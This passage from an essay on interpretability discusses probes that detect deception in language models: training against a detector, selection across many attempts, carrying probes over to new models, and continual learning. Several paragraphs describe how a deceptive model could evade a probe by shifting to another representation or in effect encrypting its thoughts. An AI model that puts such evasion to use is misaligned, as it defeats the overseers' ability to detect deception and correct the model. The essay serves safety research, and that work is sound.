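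Nanda's team has followed his argument and turned to proxy tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cited the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", and he helped develop the ones for Gemini. But in the comments on his essay about deceptive AI, he wrote that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues are impressive but do not meet that standard, because each probe was trained on the model it monitored and the probes still had error rates of several per cent.

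### Training against a detector

If developers train a model against a detector, the detector's silence no longer shows whether the model has become honest or has learned to evade it. Suppose they add the detector's score *d* to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ*d*

This formula rewards both changes equally, and nobody can say in general which one training is more likely to produce. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would still work if used this way, and note that a model's written reasoning can become less informative when developers optimise against it.

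This problem remains even if developers use the detector only to choose between finished models. If every training attempt produced a deceptive model and the detector missed 5% of them, a developer who kept trying would have a better than even chance of getting one past it within 14 attempts. Developers should therefore report the number of failed attempts as part of the evidence. They can also reserve one detector for a final check, without using it in training or selection.

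One reader of Nanda's essay pointed out that a chatbot's activations may be more trustworthy than its text, because developers put heavy training pressure on the text to make it seem friendly and much less on the activations. Developers would lose some of that advantage if they started training on the activations as well.

Deeper understanding might avoid the problem, because developers who know where a behaviour came from can remove its cause instead of training the model against the detector's warnings. The detector then remains a fair check on whether the change worked. Developers need to explain only where that one behaviour came from, not the whole model.

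One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggested that deeper methods may be harder to evade, even under equal training pressure. A probe reads one representation, so a model can evade it by using another. An account of everything that contributes to an action would include the new representation, provided that researchers updated the account after each round of training. But if the account were incomplete, the behaviour could move to a part of the model it did not cover. Another reader worried that a model might in effect encrypt its thoughts, in which case even full access to its activations might not be enough to understand them.

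### The next model

Researchers train a probe on one model's activations. The same direction will usually mean something else in the next model, so they have to train the probe again, but they can reuse the labelled data and the procedure.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built their dataset so that most labels do not depend on which model reads the transcript. Most of the 163,016 transcripts are about statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. The researchers trained probes for several models on this data, and the probes worked better on larger models. This is an encouraging sign that the method will remain useful as models grow.

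A probe's error rates carry over less reliably to a new model. The new model may misbehave in a way the old data do not cover, and the share of bad cases the probe caught in the previous model would then be a poor guide. Researchers have to measure that share again, usually on models they have deliberately given a known problem.

Finding something in one model still helps researchers decide what to look for in later ones. After Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests, for example, testers had good reason to look for the same ability in later models. A finding that something is absent carries over much less well, because all four premises have to hold again for a network with different parameters.

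A model can also change after its release. One reader asked Nanda what would happen if agents kept learning while people used them. Nanda expected interpretability tools to break only if the extra training used a sizeable fraction of the original computation, and thought that developers with the resources for that much training could also update the tools regularly. This answer covers rebuilding a detector, but developers would also have to measure its error rates again after each update. Until they did, they would not know how far to trust it when it found nothing.
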